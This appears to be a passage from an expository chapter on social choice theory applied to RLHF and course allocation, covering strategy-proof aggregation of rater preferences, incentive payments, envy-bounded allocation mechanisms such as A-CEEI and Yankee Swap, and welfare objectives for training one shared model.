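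The number can be much lower on a specialized subject. If three pharmacists answer every question about drug interactions, each controls a third of what the model learns from people about that subject, even if thousands of others rate jokes and poems. A developer choosing a shared outcome therefore needs a rule that makes honesty the best policy even for someone with a lot of influence.

### Averages and medians

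Suppose five people's ideal settings for caution are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The average is 5. If the last person reports 23 instead of 8, the average becomes 8, her ideal. Capping the scale at 10 means she can only raise the average to 5.4, but she still has a reason to exaggerate.

The median is the middle report, which is also 5 here. It stays at 5 if the last person reports 23 or any other number above 5. If she reports 0, the median drops to 4, which is farther from what she wants. The person who wants a 5 already has it, and the other three, like the last person, can't move the median closer to what they want. Nobody can gain by lying, even with only five people.

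This result doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because it covers only some kinds of preferences. Each person must have one ideal setting and like other settings less the farther those settings are from it. Someone who would accept either a very cautious model or a very bold one, but hates anything in between, doesn't meet this condition.

The median also ignores how far the losing side is from the result. If 60 people want a 6 and 40 want a 0, the median is 6, while the average of their honest reports is 3.6. Under the median, the 60 get by reporting honestly what they could get under an average only by lying, and the 40 lose the influence they would have had if everyone's honest reports were averaged.

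Medians become harder to use when a model has several features, partly because the separate medians may produce a model nobody wants. Suppose three people rate how much a model should joke, give warnings and use examples. The first wants 9 for jokes and 0 for the rest, the second wants 9 for warnings only, and the third wants 9 for examples only. The median is 0 on every feature. If people judge a model by its straight-line distance from their ideal, all three would prefer a 3 on every feature.

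Conflicting features create another difficulty. Suppose a model's answers can be brief or thorough, but not both, and three people give points to each quality. The developer takes the median for each quality and builds whichever kind of model scores higher.

| | Brief | Thorough |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 3 | 2 |
| Second person | 1 | 4 |
| Third person | 6 | 5 |
| Median | 3 | 4 |

The model will be thorough, although the first person would rather it were brief. If she reports 6 points for brevity instead of her true 3, the median for brevity rises to 6 and the model will be brief instead. If the model could be both brief and thorough, she would gain nothing by lying, because everyone gives both qualities positive points and the developer would provide both.

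### Raters who want to steer a model

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to RLHF. In its model, k raters each answer n comparisons chosen by the developer. Every output contains known amounts of certain features, and a rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of those amounts. Raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the more strongly they prefer one output to another, the more consistently they choose it.

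A strategic rater answers as if her weights were different. She can't enter a number like 23, but she can exaggerate by choosing the same way every time when her honest answers would vary. She cares about how the final model behaves, not about the reward model. The developer assumes that the raters represent the public and wants to maximize their average satisfaction.

Standard methods are not strategy-proof in this setting. Suppose there are two outputs and two features:

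| | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output B | 0.75 | 0 |

One rater puts a weight of 1 on detail and 0 on warmth, and the other does the opposite. If both are honest, output A wins with a total satisfaction of 1, against 0.75 for B, and each rater gets 0.5. If the first rater instead answers as if she disliked warmth as much as she likes detail, A appears to be worth nothing to her, its total falls to 0.5, and B wins. Her real satisfaction rises to 0.75, and the other rater's falls to zero. With slightly different preferences, the same lie also works against a method that tries to make the least satisfied rater as happy as possible.

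With more raters, the harm from one liar can be much greater. Suppose 99 raters care about accuracy, with a weight of only 1/99 each, and the hundredth cares about rhyme, with a weight of 1. Output A has almost one unit of accuracy. Output B has 0.01 units of rhyme and almost one unit of a third feature, such as alliteration, that nobody cares about. If everyone is honest, A wins by about 1 to 0.01. The hundredth rater therefore answers as if she cared only about alliteration. With the proof's exact numbers, B now narrowly wins. The raters' total satisfaction drops by 99%, and she gains only 0.01.

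In this extreme case, the hundredth rater can claim as much weight as the other 99 people combined, because the others care so little. A developer could prevent this version of the trick by scaling everyone's weights to the same total, but that would treat people with mild preferences as if they had strong ones.

### The price of perfect honesty

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a fully strategy-proof method gives k raters only 1/k of the total satisfaction they could have had. With 100 raters, that means losing 99% of it, the same loss that the liar caused.

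The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem by treating each candidate as an output with its own feature. If the RLHF method is strategy-proof, so is the election, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then leaves only dictatorships and rules that choose between two fixed outputs. Suppose the dictator values output A at 1 and output B at 0.99, while the other 99 raters value A at almost nothing and B at 1. The method chooses A, for a total value of about 1, although B would have produced nearly 100. The dictator gains only 0.01 while the others lose almost 99 in total, which is Budish and Cantillon's "callousness" on a larger scale.

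Choosing the dictator at random doesn't help. Suppose each of the 100 raters has a different favourite that is worthless to everyone else, and they all have the same second choice, which they like almost as much. A random dictator always picks their own favourite over the shared second choice. A rule that chooses between two outputs could pick the shared second choice, but only if the developer happened to include it before knowing what anyone wanted.

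The result applies when raters can have any preferences over at least three outputs. If the raters mostly agree, even a dictator's choice will suit most of them. A developer who wants a better guarantee has to assume something about the raters or the model.

### A median for reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the developer can adjust the average amount of each feature independently of the others, within fixed limits. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, then has four steps. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best fits someone's answers.)

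1. Estimate each rater's weights separately from her own comparisons.
2. Work out a range of weights that each rater could plausibly have, since the estimates are uncertain.
3. Take the median weight for each feature, for every combination of plausible weights.
4. Score each possible policy by the medians that make it look worst, and choose the policy with the best score.

The last, pessimistic step stops the developer from choosing a policy that looks good only because there is little data about it.

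If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, this method would be fully strategy-proof. The best policy would include as much as possible of any feature with a positive median weight, and as little as possible of any with a negative one. In effect, the raters would decide by majority vote whether to have more or less of each feature, and a rater gains nothing by lying in a vote between two options.

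With real data, an estimate can end up on the wrong side of zero, which can occasionally make a lie pay. The gain from lying is at most a constant times

κ × √(d/n),

leaving out a logarithmic term. Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ measures how poorly a rater's comparisons cover the things the model might do. To halve the limit, a developer needs four times as many comparisons from each rater. The comparisons also have to cover behaviour that nobody expects the final model to show. Ordinary guarantees for RLHF need good data only about the best policy, but a liar might be trying to steer the model somewhere else entirely.

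The loss in average satisfaction is at most about

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n),

with constants left out and a factor for coverage in the second term. More raters shrink the first part, which comes from using a median instead of an average. They increase the second part, though, so doubling the number of raters means collecting four times as many comparisons from each to keep it from growing. That is eight times as many comparisons in total.

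The first part of this formula relies on the median getting close to the average as more people take part. That is reasonable if preferences are spread evenly around the average, but not if a minority cares much more than the majority. In the earlier example with ten decisions, 60 people gave 4 points to one side of a question and 40 people gave 22 points to the other. If we count the second side as negative, the median is +4 and the average is −6.4. They would still have opposite signs with a million people in the same proportions. The method would let the larger group decide every question, as majority rule did.

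The assumption about independent features is also hard to satisfy. A language model can't make its answers much more thorough without making them longer, and when features conflict like this, the lie about brevity works again. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that restricted sets of policies and rewards that aren't weighted sums are still unsolved problems.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* adds a more encouraging result for ordinary RLHF. If raters can lie only about which output they prefer, and not about how strongly, then the more decisive their choices are, the closer RLHF gets to a strategy-proof rule that votes on each issue separately. But the result doesn't cover every kind of choice. In the earlier Borda count example, 21 people lied only about order, falsely ranking B last, and got output A chosen.

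### Paying for honest answers

Some researchers have instead tried using payments to encourage truthful reports. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two approaches. The first is for participants who care about the result, such as organizations that each submit a reward model for the developer to combine. It uses Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, which charge each participant for the loss their report causes everyone else.

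In the detail and warmth example, the first rater pays nothing if she is honest, because output A would win without her. If she lies and gets output B, she has to pay the 0.5 that the other rater loses. That leaves her with 0.25, half of what she would have had if she had been honest.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to methods that use payments, because people can lose money as well as get a worse outcome. But the developer has to be able to collect the money, and these methods measure satisfaction by what people are willing to pay, which gives rich people more influence. That may be acceptable when companies bid to influence advertising, as one proposal has them do, but it is harder to defend for an AI objective that is supposed to serve the public. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoided payments because collecting them is often impractical.

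Auction designers have also trained neural networks to set payments. An and Du describe a training process in which part of the program searches for the most profitable lie a bidder could tell, and the designer penalizes the network by the amount the bidder would gain from that lie. If the search misses the best lies, the network can look safe in training but fail against a bidder who finds them.

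The second approach in the survey is for annotators who don't care about the result and might rush. Since nobody can check an opinion against the facts, these schemes compare each answer with another person's. Paying people whenever they match would encourage them all to give the most common answer. A method called Peer Truth Serum corrects for this by paying more for matches on rare answers. If R is the share of past answers that were the same as yours, and C is a constant, you receive

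C/R − C for a match, and −C otherwise.

Suppose that 80% of past answers chose output A, 20% chose B, and C is 0.2. A match on A earns 0.05, a match on B earns 0.80, and a mismatch loses 0.20. Someone who hasn't read the outputs can expect to earn zero from either answer. Now suppose you read them and prefer B, which raises your estimate of the chance that another reader chooses B from 20% to 30%. Answering B then earns 0.10 on average, while answering A loses 0.025. You therefore do better by truthfully answering B, even though you still expect the other reader to choose A.

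The method depends on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. It also doesn't remove the incentive to steer the model, and an advocacy group might accept losing a few cents per answer to do so. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses Peer Truth Serum and related schemes to train a language model, but the payments are rewards for the model's own answers, in groups of 64, so the experiments don't show how human annotators would respond.

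A developer can also reward people with influence. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies workers who give feedback over many rounds while the platform adjusts their weights. To count as truthful, the system must give workers more influence or payment over the whole period for honesty than they could get by lying. As with the food banks' currency, lying in one round leaves a worker worse off later. The platform's average loss per round must also shrink towards zero.

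The difficulty is deciding who has been honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe an earlier scheme of this kind, by Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan, which looks for the most accurate labeler over time and shifts weight toward them. That makes sense when some answers are right and others are wrong. But when stakeholders want different things, no answer is more accurate than another. A developer who used agreement with the majority in place of accuracy would reduce the influence of minorities for answering honestly.

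## Envy and efficiency

Even when students report their preferences honestly, a school may not have enough seats to satisfy everyone. Suppose Ana and Ben both want the last seat in Negotiation and nothing else. Whoever misses out will envy the other. The only envy-free outcome is to leave the seat empty, just as leaving every seat in every course empty would prevent envy across the whole university. But an empty seat isn't Pareto efficient here, because either student could have taken it without making the other worse off.

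Another traditional standard, fair share, requires each of N people to get something at least as good as 1/N of everything. Budish points out that this makes no sense for courses, because nobody can take half a seat. But a schedule of several courses can be divided even though a single seat can't, so he proposes a weaker version of each standard.

### Two weaker standards

Maya and Leo can divide the two diamonds and two rocks in six ways if each takes two items. D and d are the big and small diamonds, and R and r are the big and small rocks.

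| Maya gets | Leo gets | Maya's points | Leo's points | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and d | R and r | 95 | 8 | 103 | 760 |
| D and R | d and r | 73 | 43 | 116 | 3,139 |
| D and r | d and R | 72 | 45 | 117 | 3,240 |
| d and R | D and r | 28 | 55 | 83 | 1,540 |
| d and r | D and R | 27 | 57 | 84 | 1,539 |
| R and r | D and d | 5 | 92 | 97 | 460 |

Envy bounded by one good means that whenever one person envies another, removing a single item from the envied person's share would end the envy. Suppose Maya has D and r, and Leo has d and R. Leo envies Maya because he values her pair at 55 points and his own at 45. But without the big diamond, she would have only a rock that he values at 3 points, so this outcome meets the standard.

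If Maya chooses first in a serial dictatorship, she takes both diamonds and Leo gets two rocks. This fails the envy test because Leo would still prefer her bundle even if she gave up the big diamond. The small diamond is worth 40 points to him, and his two rocks are worth 8 in total.

The maximin share is what a person could guarantee by dividing everything into N bundles and taking whichever one the others left:

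maximin share = the value of the worst bundle, in the division that makes the worst bundle as good as possible.

Leo's worst pair is worth 8 if he puts the diamonds together, 43 if he puts D with R, and 45 if he puts D with r. His maximin share is therefore 45, and the same calculation gives Maya a share of 28. The outcome in the third row gives both at least their shares, while the dictatorship leaves Leo 37 points short.

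When budgets are close enough, A-CEEI bounds envy by one good, meaning that a student who envies another's bundle would stop if some one item were removed from it. Suppose instead that Leo would still envy Maya whichever one of her k items she gave up. Each of those smaller bundles must cost more than his budget, or he would have bought it. Adding up the k inequalities shows that her full bundle costs more than k/(k − 1) times his budget. Her budget would therefore have to be more than twice his if she had two courses, and more than 1.25 times his if she had five. Wharton's budget lottery creates far smaller differences.

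A-CEEI only approximates the maximin share. Some prices lead to the outcome in the second row, where Leo gets 43 points instead of 45. In this example, Budish can guarantee that each person gets a diamond, but not that the person with the small diamond also gets the better rock.

Both standards are weak when people get few items. If Maya and Leo had only one diamond and one rock to divide, whoever got the rock would have a full maximin share, and removing the diamond would end the envy. Serial dictatorship therefore passes both tests when everyone needs just one thing. Echenique, Goel and Lee (2025) argue in *Swap Bounded Envy* that bounding envy by one good can be too weak for larger bundles as well. For example, suppose two students each get a dorm room for each of four years, and one has the better room every year. Taking away one of her rooms would leave her with nowhere to live for a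 year, so the other student would stop envying her and the standard would count the allocation as fair. The paper instead studies a test based on swapping one item for another.

### Where the conflict lies

All six outcomes in the table are Pareto efficient, including both dictatorships, because any change that helps one person hurts the other. Pareto efficiency therefore doesn't distinguish a 72–45 split from a 95–8 split.

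Total welfare does distinguish between them, but Leo can change which outcome has the highest total by multiplying his scores by ten. Under Nash welfare, the third row would still have the highest product, because all six products would grow by the same factor. Procaccia, Shah, Wang and three co-authors proved in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* that an allocation that maximizes the product is Pareto efficient, and that any envy one person has of another's bundle disappears if some single good is removed from that bundle. Their result applies when the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items.

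A school can therefore have bounded envy and efficiency together, but it is harder to get honest reports as well. Leo could get the big diamond under the Nash rule with the same exaggerated report that worked when the rule maximized total points. The theorems about bundles show that only dictatorships satisfy both efficiency and strict versions of truthfulness, and dictatorships fail both of Budish's fairness standards.

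### Before and after the draw

Ana and Ben could toss a coin for the last seat in Negotiation. Neither envies the other before the toss, because they have equal chances, but afterwards the loser envies the winner.

A lottery can be fair before the draw and still end very badly for someone. Budish describes two earlier procedures that would apply to Maya and Leo if there were no limit on how many items each could take. Both would give Maya about an 83% chance of getting only the big diamond and a 17% chance of getting nothing. Leo would get everything she didn't. Each prefers their own chances to the other's, but if Maya is unlucky, she gets nothing and Leo gets all four items. Budish thinks administrators would find it hard to adopt a rule that looked fair only before the draw.

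Unlike with envy, the stricter test for efficiency comes before the draw. Random serial dictatorship passes only the test after the draw, as Ana and Ben's first example showed.

Budish also calls random serial dictatorship envy-free before the draw, but this isn't always true. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each need one more course, and three courses have one seat left:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
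|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Negotiation | Venture Capital | Tax Law |
| Ben | Negotiation | Tax Law | Venture Capital |
| Chloe | Venture Capital | Negotiation | Tax Law |

There are six possible orders. Ana gets Negotiation in three of them, Venture Capital in one and Tax Law in two. Chloe gets Venture Capital in five and Tax Law in one. If Ana values Negotiation at 100 points, Venture Capital at 90 and Tax Law at 0, her own chances are worth 65 points to her and Chloe's would be worth 75. Everyone had the same chance of going first, but Chloe had less competition for her favourite.

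A-CEEI has this problem too, because each draw of the budget lottery can lead to different prices. Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025), in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, propose an alternative with one list of prices that has to work on average across all possible budgets. Every student faces the same prices and the same odds of each budget, so no student can prefer another's chances. If the possible budgets are also close together, envy after the draw is bounded by one good. As in A-CEEI, some courses may end up slightly over or under capacity.

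Limited seats add a complication, because chances that look possible for each student separately may be impossible together. *Fairness and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova, 2026) gives an example with two students and two single dorm rooms over four years. One student has an equal chance of spending all four years in room A or all four in room B. The other has an equal chance of alternating A, B, A, B or B, A, B, A. On average, each room has one occupant every year. But if the first student spends all four years in room A, the second must spend all four in room B, which neither alternating sequence allows.

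Echenique and colleagues therefore choose a single lottery over complete allocations for all the students. They prove that some such lottery is always envy-free and Pareto efficient before the draw, and that Lindahl prices can support it. The lottery between A and B for 100 stakeholders also came from a Lindahl equilibrium. The guarantee doesn't limit how much anyone will envy the winners after the draw.

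### The Amherst data

Bissias and colleagues compared four rules using the preferences of computer science students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. In May 2024, just after final exams, they offered all 2,308 students in the department a $10 gift card to rate the courses for the coming autumn. They received 1,065 responses, but 256 didn't give the student's year and another 109 included no preferences. That left 700 usable responses, from about half of the first-years but only a fifth of the seniors.

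The researchers then turned each student's ratings into a list of approved courses. The list contained her ten highest-rated courses and any others tied with the tenth, but no course she had rated 1, the lowest score and the default. Her satisfaction was the number of approved courses she received that didn't clash, up to the number she wanted to take. The department limited undergraduates to six courses and graduate students to four.

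This method gives no advantage to a student who rates everything highly. It also discards most of the information in the ratings, because a student's first choice counts the same as her tenth. The study can show how many acceptable courses students would get, but not how much they would like them.

### Yankee Swap

Three of the four rules were a serial dictatorship like the one Amherst uses, a draft, and an optimization program that maximizes the total number of approved courses. In the dictatorship, doctoral students chose first, then master's students, then undergraduates from seniors down to first-years, with a random order within each group. The fourth rule was Yankee Swap, which takes its name from a party game in which guests can take one another's gifts. It works in turns:

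1. The student with the fewest approved courses goes next, with ties broken by seniority and then at random.
2. If an approved course has a free seat that fits her schedule, she takes it.
3. If not, she may take a seat from another student who can replace it with a different approved course. That student may in turn take a seat from a third, and so on, as long as the last one in the chain takes a free seat.
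4. If no such chain exists, she keeps what she has and gets no more turns.

Suppose Ben has taken the last seat in Negotiation but also approves of Statistics, which has room. Ana approves only of Negotiation. In a draft, she would get nothing. Under Yankee Swap, she takes Ben's seat and he moves to Statistics, so each has one approved course. At Amherst, such chains of swaps were often no longer than two or three.

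When every approved course counts as one point and clashes follow a simple pattern, Yankee Swap makes the worst-off student as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. It also maximizes total points and the Nash product, and it meets a stricter limit on envy: if one student envies another's schedule, removing any one course from that schedule eliminates the envy. These guarantees can fail when a course clashes with two others that don't clash with each other. Most Amherst courses use standard time slots, which largely prevents such clashes.

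Yankee Swap is also strategy-proof under these conditions. The dictatorship theorems don't apply because they cover students who can rank courses, whereas these students only approve or disapprove. But real students have favourites. If Ben prefers Negotiation to Statistics, he can leave Statistics off his list so that Ana can't take his seat in Negotiation. He might end up with fewer courses, but he may think that's worth the risk. The simulations assume that nobody does this.

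### The results at Amherst

To simulate the whole department, the researchers kept the real responses and added synthetic students with similar preferences, repeating this 100 times. *Scaling Fair and Efficient Course Allocation* (Navarrete Díaz, Cousins and colleagues), a shorter version of the same study, reports the average number of courses per student and the standard deviation, which measures how unequal the numbers were. The last column below is calculated from those averages and the 7,389 seats available.

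| | Average courses | Standard deviation | Students with none | Empty seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship | 2.99 | 1.40 | about 110 | about 490 |
| Draft | 3.02 | 1.26 | about 40 | about 420 |
| Yankee Swap | 3.10 | 0.98 | 0 | about 230 |

The averages differ by only about a tenth of a course. The main difference is among the worst-off students, because the dictatorship leaves one student in 21 without a single approved course. The dictatorship also produced the most envy, the draft less, and Yankee Swap the least. The researchers measured envy by counting every pair in which one student would have got more approved courses from the other's schedule. The scale on their chart for the full department goes up to 60,000, out of about 5.3 million possible pairs.

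The optimization program was too slow for more than about 500 students, so it was tested on groups of 471. It gave students an average of 3.08 courses, the same as Yankee Swap, but distributed them about as unequally as the dictatorship did. The standard deviation was 1.44, compared with 1.42 for the dictatorship and 0.96 for Yankee Swap. This can happen because a program that only counts seats gives the same score whether two students get three courses each or one gets all six.

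The gap widened when the researchers added students without adding seats. Under the dictatorship, the number of students with no courses rose steadily. Yankee Swap aims to give everyone one course before anyone gets a second, so large numbers of students got no courses only when students began to outnumber seats.

The simulated dictatorship was probably fairer than the real one. In the simulation, students took only courses they wanted to keep, but Amherst students often register for extra courses and drop some later, which leaves fewer seats for those who register after them.

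The researchers only simulated these rules, although the study's title begins with "Deploying". *Yankee Swap* (2022), which introduced the algorithm, mentions work with the registrar's office to implement it at Amherst. But under UMass Amherst's *Spring 2027 Appointment Schedule*, students still register by seniority, at random times within each class year. Seniors started on November 9, 2026, and first-years on December 1. University officials told the researchers that one advantage of the old system is that students know their schedules as soon as they finish registering, without having to report all their preferences.

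### Three objectives for a shared model

Yankee Swap could maximize the total of students' scores, their product and the score of the worst-off student at once because every approved course was worth one point. An AI developer can't expect one model to maximize all three. The developer can't use envy to choose among them either, because everyone shares the same model, and so has to decide how to combine the rewards that different groups get from it.

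*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) sets out the usual options. For n groups with rewards u₁ to uₙ, they are:

- average: (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n
- worst-off: the smallest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ
- Nash: (u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ)^(1/n)

Taking the nth root keeps the Nash figure on the same scale as the rewards without changing which model has the highest product. Suppose a developer has three candidate models and two groups of equal size:

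| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Worst-off | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 1 | **5.5** | 1 | 3.2 |
| Model B | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 | **4.6** |
| Model C | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** | 4 |

Each objective picks a different model. Nash welfare responds to proportional changes. Moving from A to B cuts group 1's reward by 30% but triples group 2's, so the product rises. Moving from B to C cuts group 1's reward by 43% and raises group 2's by only 33%, so the product falls. The worst-off objective ranks C above B, and would do so even if group 1 had a million members and group 2 had ten.

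Nash welfare can account for group size if the developer multiplies the rewards of individual people instead of groups. If 90% of the people were in group 1, it would then choose model A, while the worst-off objective would still choose C. A developer who uses the worst-off objective therefore has to decide carefully what counts as a group, since even a very small one can determine the result.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites a well-known argument for the average, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that individuals and society all judge risky choices by expected utility, that society treats everyone alike, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Under these conditions, society has to maximize the sum of individual utilities.

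The last condition is the easiest to doubt. Suppose one model gives both groups a reward of 5. The alternative is to toss a coin between a model that gives them 10 and 0 and one that gives them 0 and 10. Both groups expect 5 either way, so Harsanyi's theorem requires society to be indifferent. Someone who cares about fairness after the draw would choose the first model, because the coin toss is certain to leave one group with nothing.

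### From MaxMin-RLHF to later experiments

Standard RLHF can miss even the highest average, as *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* showed. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposed learning a separate reward function for each group and then training one model to maximize

the smallest group's expected reward − β × the distance from the original model,

where "smallest" refers to the reward, not the size of the group. The idea comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory. *Projection Optimization* (2025) later recovered this objective as the extreme case of a more general method, so a developer doesn't have to choose between caring only about the average and caring only about the worst-off group.

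*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes 2024 work by Zhong and colleagues, who trained a single model under all three objectives. The 2026 paper uses a welfare objective earlier in the process, to decide whose feedback a developer should collect.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compares several ways of combining rewards, though not Nash welfare. The researchers trained a small Google model, Gemma-2B, to predict how people in different countries had answered an international opinion survey. Each country counted as one group and scored the model's answers. They combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest or the highest, or by an adaptive method that gives more weight to countries the model has served badly so far.

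In one test, the model ranked the possible answers to each survey question, and a country's score depended on how many were in the right position, with more credit for the top ones. These were the results on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Rule used in training | Average country | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Lowest score | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Average score | 0.58 | 0.47 |
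| Highest score | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Training on the lowest score did not help the worst-served country, which did slightly better under averaging. The average country also did better under averaging. Srewa and colleagues recommend the adaptive method and report that it scored 0.61 for the worst-served country, but their table lists 0.61 as the method's average score. The differences for the worst-served country are too small to give much reason to prefer any of the rules. The researchers also note that satisfying different groups at once may be relatively easy with this survey.

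One possible reason for the poor result is that their rule took the lowest score on each question separately. Suppose a model's answers give two groups rewards of 10 and 0 on one question and 0 and 10 on the next. Each group averages 5, so the MaxMin-RLHF objective is 5, but a rule that takes the lowest score on each question gives 0 both times. The second rule therefore discourages answers that favor each group in turn, even if every group would do better over many questions. The difference resembles that between judging a lottery's fairness before the draw and after it. *APPA* (2026), which develops the adaptive approach further, evaluates the worst-off group by its average over all test questions.

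*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) reports a larger benefit for the people a model serves worst. It tests a training method called CurriPO on populations of 12 and 100 users and measures the results by Nash welfare and the worst-off user's satisfaction. Most competing methods left at least one user with almost no satisfaction, which also pulls the Nash product towards zero. CurriPO had the highest Nash welfare in all 16 settings and did best for the worst-off user in 15. This is good evidence that a single model can leave fewer people badly served. It doesn't show which objective developers should train on, because the experiment used both measures to judge the trained models.

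### What counts as zero

The worst-off and Nash objectives both depend on how the developer measures each group's reward. Comparisons can't settle this, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to every reward for group 2 would change none of its predictions, but it would change the choice between the three models:

| | Original rewards | Add 10 to group 2 | Multiply group 2 by 10 |
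|---|---|---|---|
| Average chooses | A | A | C |
| Worst-off chooses | C | A | A |
| Nash chooses | B | A | B |

Adding the constant doesn't change how the models rank by average reward, since all three gain the same amount. It can change the ranking under the worst-off objective, because group 2 no longer looks worst off under any model. It can also change the ranking by Nash welfare, because a gain from 11 to 13 is proportionally much smaller than a gain from 1 to 3. The product used in Nash welfare can also become meaningless if some rewards are negative, as Bradley–Terry rewards often are. Two groups with rewards of −5 would have the same product as two groups with rewards of 5.

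Multiplying one group's rewards by a positive constant can change which option maximizes the average reward or the reward of the worst-off group, but not which option maximizes Nash welfare. In a Bradley–Terry model, the spread of a group's rewards depends on how consistently its members choose, so a group of careful annotators can appear to have more at stake than a group of tired ones.

The choice of measure also mattered in the survey experiment. When Srewa and colleagues trained the model using a score based on how many pairs of answers were in the right order, but evaluated it with the position score, the highest-score rule did best for the worst-served country, reaching 0.44 compared with 0.40 for averaging. Averaging had done best when they used the position score for both training and evaluation.

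A developer could set zero at the reward each group gets from the original model, so that Nash welfare multiplies the groups' gains from training. This treats the original model as a fair starting point, which is hard to defend if it already served some groups much better than others. The developer could instead score each group's worst candidate model 0 and its best 100. That makes the scales comparable but, like giving everyone the same number of points, it assumes every group has the same amount at stake. The developer can at least repeat the calculation with several reasonable zeros and scales to see whether the same model scores highest each time.

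## Honest mistakes in reporting preferences

The Amherst simulations treated students' ratings as accurate, so giving a student a course she had rated highly by mistake counted as a success. A-CEEI relies even more on accurate reports, but it needs each student to rank far more schedules than she could list. Wharton therefore needed a preference language, a format for short reports from which software could work out the full ranking. It also needed evidence that students could use the language.

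### What Wharton's language can express

Students give each course a score from 0 to 100, and any course they leave blank gets 0. They can also pick two courses and add or subtract up to 200 points for getting both. The software then calculates

value of a schedule = scores of its courses + adjustments for its pairs,

with half-credit courses counting half as much.

Budish and colleagues use the example of a student interested in entrepreneurship and venture capital. Suppose she scores the two courses 80 and 70. If they would be more useful together, she can add 40 points, which makes the pair worth 190. If she wants either course but not both, she can subtract 150 points. The pair is then worth nothing, so the computer will never buy her both.

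Some preferences don't fit this format. Suppose Ana has room for three more courses, and three of those on offer lead to a certificate. She would most like to take all three. Failing that, she would like to try just one, because a second would take up a place without earning her the certificate. She gives each of the three courses 50 points and every other course 40. Two certificate courses and one other course are then worth 140, while one certificate course and two others are worth only 130. To reverse that order, Ana has to subtract more than 10 points, say 20, for each pair of certificate courses in a schedule. But her favourite schedule contains three such pairs, so its value falls from 150 to 90, which is less than the 120 for a schedule with no certificate courses. Changing the scores doesn't help. Ana needs a bonus that applies only if she gets all three.

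Wharton's designers considered adjustments for three or more courses but decided these would make the form too complicated. Instead, students can see their highest-scoring schedules displayed as calendars, with the total value of each. If the order looks wrong, they can change their scores and check again. Ana would at least see that the ranking didn't match her preferences.

### Two mechanisms and up to 19 choices

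In late 2011, before Wharton decided to switch, Budish and Kessler brought 132 of its MBA students into a computer lab in eight sessions. The students chose from 25 real course sections planned for the next term, with three to five seats in each. Everyone used both the existing points auction and A-CEEI, and half of the sessions began with the auction. The auction had four rounds instead of the usual nine. For A-CEEI, students had ten minutes to enter their scores and adjustments, and they could view the ten highest-ranked schedules.

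The hard part was finding out what the students really wanted. Budish and Kessler showed each student up to 19 pairs of schedules, asked which schedule in each pair she preferred and how strongly, and treated her answers as her true preferences. They reasoned that choosing between two schedules is much easier than describing preferences over all possible schedules, which numbered about 50,000 even in the lab. Assigning students made-up values for the courses, as in the laboratory experiments on Michigan's auction, would not have helped, because students could have just copied those values into the form.

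One pair consisted of the schedules the student had received from the two mechanisms. She saw this pair at the beginning and again at the end, with the sides swapped. Up to 12 pairs tested for envy by comparing her own schedule with one that another student in the session had received. The rest compared her A-CEEI schedule with those she would have received if her budget had been 10% or 30% larger or smaller.

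The table shows how the 132 students fared, first according to these choices and then according to the scores they had entered.

| | Judged by choices | Judged by scores |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred their A-CEEI schedule | 56 | 79 |
| Preferred their auction schedule | 42 | 35 |
| Had no clear preference | 17 | 1 |
| Got the same schedule from both | 17 | 17 |
| Had less envy under A-CEEI | 40 | 35 |
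| Had less envy under the auction | 23 | 4 |
| Had no envy, or equal envy, under both | 69 | 93 |

Judged by their choices, students somewhat preferred A-CEEI. If the two mechanisms were equally good, A-CEEI would do at least this well by luck about 9% of the time. Students in the same session compete for the same seats, so it is safer to count sessions than individuals. A-CEEI had more supporters in six sessions and tied in the other two, which would happen by luck less than 2% of the time. Slightly different definitions of a preference raise that figure to 11%. For envy, the result is stronger when counting individuals, with a difference this large occurring by luck about 2% of the time. A-CEEI produced less envy in five sessions, more in one and the same amount in two.

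A-CEEI wins much more easily when the results are judged by scores. Budish and Kessler use the difference between the columns to estimate the harm from reporting errors, and treat the second column as an upper limit on what better reporting could achieve. The limit is generous because A-CEEI used the mistaken scores to assign courses and the auction didn't. If a student types 90 for a course she values at 60, A-CEEI may assign her the course and be rated higher for it, while the auction is rated lower for leaving it out. A developer who judges an AI model only by the reward model used to train it will get a similarly inflated result.

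### Where the errors came from

Across 1,661 choices, students' scores predicted the schedule they preferred 84% of the time, and 92% of the time when they said their preference was strong. The schedule a student rejected scored more than 100 points higher, the most a single course can be worth, in only 2.4% of choices. Smaller errors were common, and three quarters of the students made at least one choice that contradicted their scores.

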